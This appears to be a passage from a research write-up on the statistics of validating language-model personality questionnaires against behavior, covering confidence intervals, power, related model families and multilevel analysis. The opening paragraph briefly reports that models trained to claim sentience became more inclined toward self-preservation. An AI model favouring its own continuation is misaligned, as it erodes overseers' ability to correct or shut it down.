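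Training on behavior alone is therefore the better test of an existing questionnaire. It comes closest to the causal definition of validity, especially if the researcher assigns the trait levels at random. A positive result still applies most directly to differences that this kind of training creates. In released models, developers may also have trained the self-descriptions, which can affect behavior. For instance, when Hunter and colleagues trained models to claim to be sentient, the models also became more inclined toward self-preservation.

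## What a small number of models can show

A correlation over released models often uses only 10 to 50 data points. With so few, another equally reasonable choice of models could give a very different result.

### How wide the intervals are

Sample correlations don't scatter evenly around the true value, because r can't go above 1. The usual remedy is a transformation that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced:

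$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For r = 0.40, Fisher's z is 0.424. With 25 models, its standard error is 1/√22, or 0.213. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 0.006 to 0.841, which converts back to correlations from 0.01 to 0.69. The calculation assumes that the scores are roughly normal and that the models are independent draws from one population.

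| Models | 95% interval for an observed 0.40 | Smallest significant r | Chance of significance if the true r is 0.20 | Chance if the true r is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.31 to 0.82 | 0.63 | 8% | 21% |
| 25 | 0.01 to 0.69 | 0.40 | 16% | 52% |
| 50 | 0.14 to 0.61 | 0.28 | 29% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 | 0.20 | 52% | 99% |

With 10 models, an observed correlation of 0.40 between a questionnaire and another measure is compatible with a true correlation that is strongly positive or slightly negative.

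The last two columns give the approximate power of a study, which is its chance of finding a significant result when the relation is real. Reaching 80% power requires about 3 + (2.80/z)² models, where z is the transformed true correlation. That is 47 models for a true correlation of 0.40, in line with Contreras's figure of about 50, and about 190 for a true correlation of 0.20. Very few studies have that many models, though the questionnaire study of 244 models does.

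The same difficulty affects studies that validate a new benchmark by comparing it with established ones, a practice described in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024). *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites later advice from Perlitz's team to use at least ten models, because correlations from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are in them. The persuasion study used 15 models and put the standard error of a rank correlation near zero at about 0.27, which is small enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none, but too large to distinguish a correlation of 0.20 from one of 0.50.

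Psychologists who want a precise value, and not just a significant one, use far larger samples. Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, recalculated the correlation between two questionnaire scales each time another person joined an online study. It was 0.69 after 20 people and 0.26 after 274. In their simulations with a true correlation of 0.40, it took 181 people before the estimate had an 80% chance of staying within 0.10 of the true value from then on. (The article defines this margin in units of z, but a coding error, which nicebread, in *corEvol*, documents alongside the corrected code, meant that the simulation applied it to r.)

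### Why significant results are too large

With few models, only a large correlation is statistically significant. The threshold is 0.71 with 8 models and 0.63 with 10. If the true correlation is 0.20, a significant positive correlation from 10 models overstates it at least threefold, and by a factor of about three and a half on average. About 7% of the significant results would be negative.

*Beyond Power Calculations* recommends that researchers estimate the risks of a wrong sign and of exaggeration when they plan a study. Exaggeration does the most harm when researchers publish mainly their significant results. If a dozen teams each tested 10 models, probably one would find a significant correlation, and a reader who saw only that one would conclude that the questionnaire worked well. The relation between neuroticism and cautious card play in the 11-model study may be exaggerated, because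 its standardized slope of 0.63 is barely above 0.60, the smallest significant correlation with 11 models.

A result that isn't significant can be just as misleading. With 25 models, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.40 about half the time.

### Why related models count for less

Suppose one developer trains three models on the same examples of how to talk about themselves and how to respond to risky requests. All three might then describe themselves as bold but act cautiously. Because they share this training, their results are closer to one piece of evidence against the questionnaire than to three.

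For n models in families of equal size m, the effective number of models is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y}$$

Here ρₓ is the correlation between two members of the same family on the first measure, and ρᵧ is the same correlation on the second. The approximation works best when the true correlation between the measures is small. The formula multiplies ρₓ and ρᵧ because members of a family provide redundant evidence only if they are similar on both measures. If their self-reports are similar but they behave independently, each member is still a separate test of whether self-reports and behavior are correlated.

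With 25 models in five families of five, and a within-family similarity of 0.5 on both measures, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so the models provide about as much information as 12.5 independent ones. The interval around an observed correlation of 0.40 then runs from −0.21 to 0.79, compared with 0.01 to 0.69 for 25 independent models. Adding models from the same five families would raise the effective number, but never above 5/0.25 = 20.

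Contreras's sample was better than this because it covered 17 developers. It included four models from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, two from DeepSeek, and one from each of the others. Assuming the same similarity of 0.5, a version of the formula for families of unequal size gives an effective number of about 20. The real figure could be higher or lower, since nobody has measured how similar the families are on these traits.

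Contreras also recalculated every correlation 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. The correlation between self-reported verbosity and human ratings, 0.40 in the full sample, ranged from 0.20 to 0.47. The correlation between self-reported responsiveness and LLM judges' ratings varied less, from 0.47 to 0.59. The questionnaire scale for verbosity also depended more on one developer than the scales for other traits did. When Contreras repeated the factor analysis without OpenAI's models, the similarity between the new and original item patterns for verbosity was only 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.95 is the usual standard for calling two patterns equivalent. The self-reported verbosity of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Nano, was 3.7 standard deviations below the average, and such an extreme point can dominate a correlation over 25 models.

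Leaving out families tests whether a result depends on any one of them, but the resulting range isn't a confidence interval, because every recalculation keeps most of the same models. *RehearsalBench* (2026) compared how 12 models ranked on a benchmark about changes in companies with how they ranked on 33 real changes, and found a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation stayed at or above 0.90 whichever model was left out, but the lower end of its 95% interval was 0.50.

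### Finding the families

Developers' names are an imperfect guide to which models are related, since one company may build on another's model. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) adapted a method that biologists use for species, drawing family trees of 111 open and 45 closed models based on how similar their outputs were. The trees largely matched the known relationships, and the distances between models predicted their benchmark scores, so related models tend to perform alike. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a similar tree for 305 models, which can reveal close relationships that no developer has documented. A researcher could use such a tree to define the families before calculating an effective number. But models with similar outputs in general may still differ on the trait being studied, so it would be better still to check how similar the trait scores are within each family.

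Models from different developers can also have a lot in common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so they were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges were worth only about two.

These figures describe errors on individual items, so they don't imply that 32 models are worth only two data points in a correlation over models. A mistake that every model makes adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the correlation. Similarities that only some developers' models share, perhaps because they trained on the same data, are a problem because they create larger families than the names suggest.

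### A thousand conditions of one model

Varying personas or steering doses increases the number of scores without increasing the number of models. Suppose one model answers a questionnaire and plays a card game under 1,000 personas, and the scores correlate at 0.40. Fisher's formula gives an interval from 0.35 to 0.45, which is a reasonable estimate of the correlation that another 1,000 personas of the same kind would produce in that model. For a claim about language models in general, the study has only one subject, and the interval doesn't measure how much the correlation would differ in another model.

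In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) warns against this mistake, which statisticians call pseudoreplication. Lin compares a model that answers 40 prompts to a person who reads 40 sentences in a psychology experiment, which gives the researcher 40 observations but only one participant.

The arithmetic strongly favors more models. Suppose the true within-model correlation, on Fisher's scale, has a standard deviation of τ across models, and a study tests k models under c independent conditions each. The standard error of the average is then about

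$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \frac{1}{c-3}}{k}}$$

If the true correlation varies across models with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.3, the average correlation from five models with 30 conditions each has a standard error of 0.16. Raising the number of conditions to 1,000 per model lowers the standard error only to 0.13, while using 10 models with 30 conditions each lowers it to 0.11. So 300 pairs of scores from 10 models give a more precise estimate than 5,000 pairs from five. A τ of 0.3 is also fairly modest, given that the within-model correlations for honesty in the 11-model study ranged from near zero to 0.97. A researcher with only one model can't estimate τ at all.

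Even for claims about a single model, the conditions may provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Serapio-García and colleagues, for example, used each biography in 25 of their 1,250 profiles. If two profiles with the same biography had a similarity of 0.8 on both measures, the formula for related models would give an effective number of about 76. Repeated runs add even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the most repetitive model, further ratings could never have raised this number above 1.13.

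Intervals that ignore such dependence become more misleading as a study grows. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test items increased. The extra items narrowed the intervals but did not reduce the errors due to the choice of prompt and judge. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% too small.

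In Contreras's study, a test of the verbosity correlations across 20 prompts gave a p-value of 0.008, but all 20 correlations used the same 25 models and the same self-reports. The result is evidence that the relation would appear again among these models with new prompts, and much weaker evidence that it would appear among new models. When Contreras analyzed all 906 human ratings together, the conclusion about verbosity depended on how the analysis handled repeated models. The p-value was 0.011 with standard errors clustered by model, but 0.10 in a mixed-effects model with separate random effects for models, replies and raters. An analysis that resampled whole models didn't find a clear effect either.

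### More measures than models

Measuring five traits by questionnaire, behavior and probe gives 15 measures, with 105 correlations between them in a table of the kind Campbell and Fiske proposed. Only 15 of these correlations are between two methods measuring the same trait. Another 30 are between different traits measured by the same method, and 60 are between different traits measured by different methods.

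If all the true correlations were zero, about five of the 105 would still be significant at the usual threshold. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 10 models, a correlation would then have to exceed about 0.89 to be significant. A researcher who decided in advance to test only the 15 same-trait correlations would still need about 0.82. Contreras ran into this problem when comparing the five new scales with the Big Five. The largest of the 25 correlations was 0.53, which would be clearly significant as a single test with 25 models, but none were significant after correction.

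A correlation matrix over 10 models also has a rank of at most 9, however many measures it contains, because the models can differ in at most nine independent ways once each measure's average has been subtracted. No correction can remove this limit. A regression on nine of the measures would normally reproduce any tenth one perfectly, even if all the scores were random. Researchers therefore can't use such a matrix to test whether a questionnaire and a game still agree after controlling for the other 13 measures, or to fit an ordinary factor model with separate factors for traits and methods. With so few models, it makes more sense to study one or two traits and choose the comparison traits in advance.

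### What the remedies cost

The most useful design runs every model under the same set of conditions. It gives a within-model correlation for each model and a between-model correlation over the models' averages. Every measure has to be run on each combination of model and condition, so a small pilot is worthwhile. In Messing's safety example, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at 9 times the cost. Running every combination in the study would have cost about 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%.

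Researchers can analyze a crossed design with a multilevel model, which estimates an overall relation and how much individual models depart from it. For condition i of model j, with self-report x and behavior y,

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_j + (\beta_W + v_j)(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j) + \beta_B\,\bar{x}_j + e_{ij}$$

β_W is the average slope within models, v_j is the difference between model j's slope and that average, and β_B is the slope between models. The term u_j allows each model its own level of behavior. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual benchmarks, uses a similar equation in which every model family has its own intercept and its own slope for the effect of size on accuracy. *DEPART* (2026) recommends a Bayesian version for data in which models, benchmarks and languages are crossed and many combinations have only one observation.

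The variation in slopes is often as informative as the average. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) divides the squared average slope by itself plus the variance of the slopes. For the slope of benchmark scores on model size, across more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, this ratio was 0.53, so the variance between groups was nearly as large as the squared average. If the ratio were similar for self-report and behavior, the average relation would be a poor guide to any particular model.

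Multilevel analysis uses the data well, but the between-model slope still has only one data point per model. Lin suggests using at least about 20 models for stable estimates of between-model variation, and says that results from fewer than five should count only as descriptions of those models. The calculations can also fail on small samples, as they did for deference in Contreras's study.

To allow for related models, a researcher can draw whole families at random with replacement, recalculate the correlation each time, and take the interval from the spread of the results. This keeps related models together without requiring an estimate of how similar they are, but it works poorly when there are few families. Five families can produce only 126 different samples, and some of those contain the same family five times. Lin therefore recommends using this method to check other methods, not to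 make up for a small sample.

Reporting intervals instead of significance tests takes no extra effort and prevents some mistakes. In Contreras's study, the correlation between self-report and human ratings was not significant for either guardedness or verbosity. But the interval for guardedness, −0.49 to 0.16, excludes a strong positive correlation, while the interval for verbosity, −0.18 to 0.70, does not. A company that needed a correlation of at least 0.5 could reject the guardedness scale but would need more evidence to decide about verbosity.

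Open-weight models are the easiest way to enlarge a sample, since anyone can download and run them. But Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, and that treating them as independent makes results look too precise. Fifty variants of three base models might add less information than five models from new developers. Adding variants could also change the population being studied, because few people use most of them. Variants are more useful if the researcher chooses ones that differ on the trait and analyzes them by model family.

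If a study can't add models, better measurement may help most. The human ratings of verbosity in Contreras's study had a reliability of only 0.31. Doubling that would take about 3.6 times as many ratings, which would raise payments from about $380 to about $1,400 at $2.50 per rater. If the estimate of 0.71 for the correlation without rating noise is right, the expected correlation would rise from 0.40 to 0.56, and the power of a study with the same 25 models would rise from about 50% to about 85%. The confidence interval would still be wide, from 0.21 to 0.78, but would no longer include zero.
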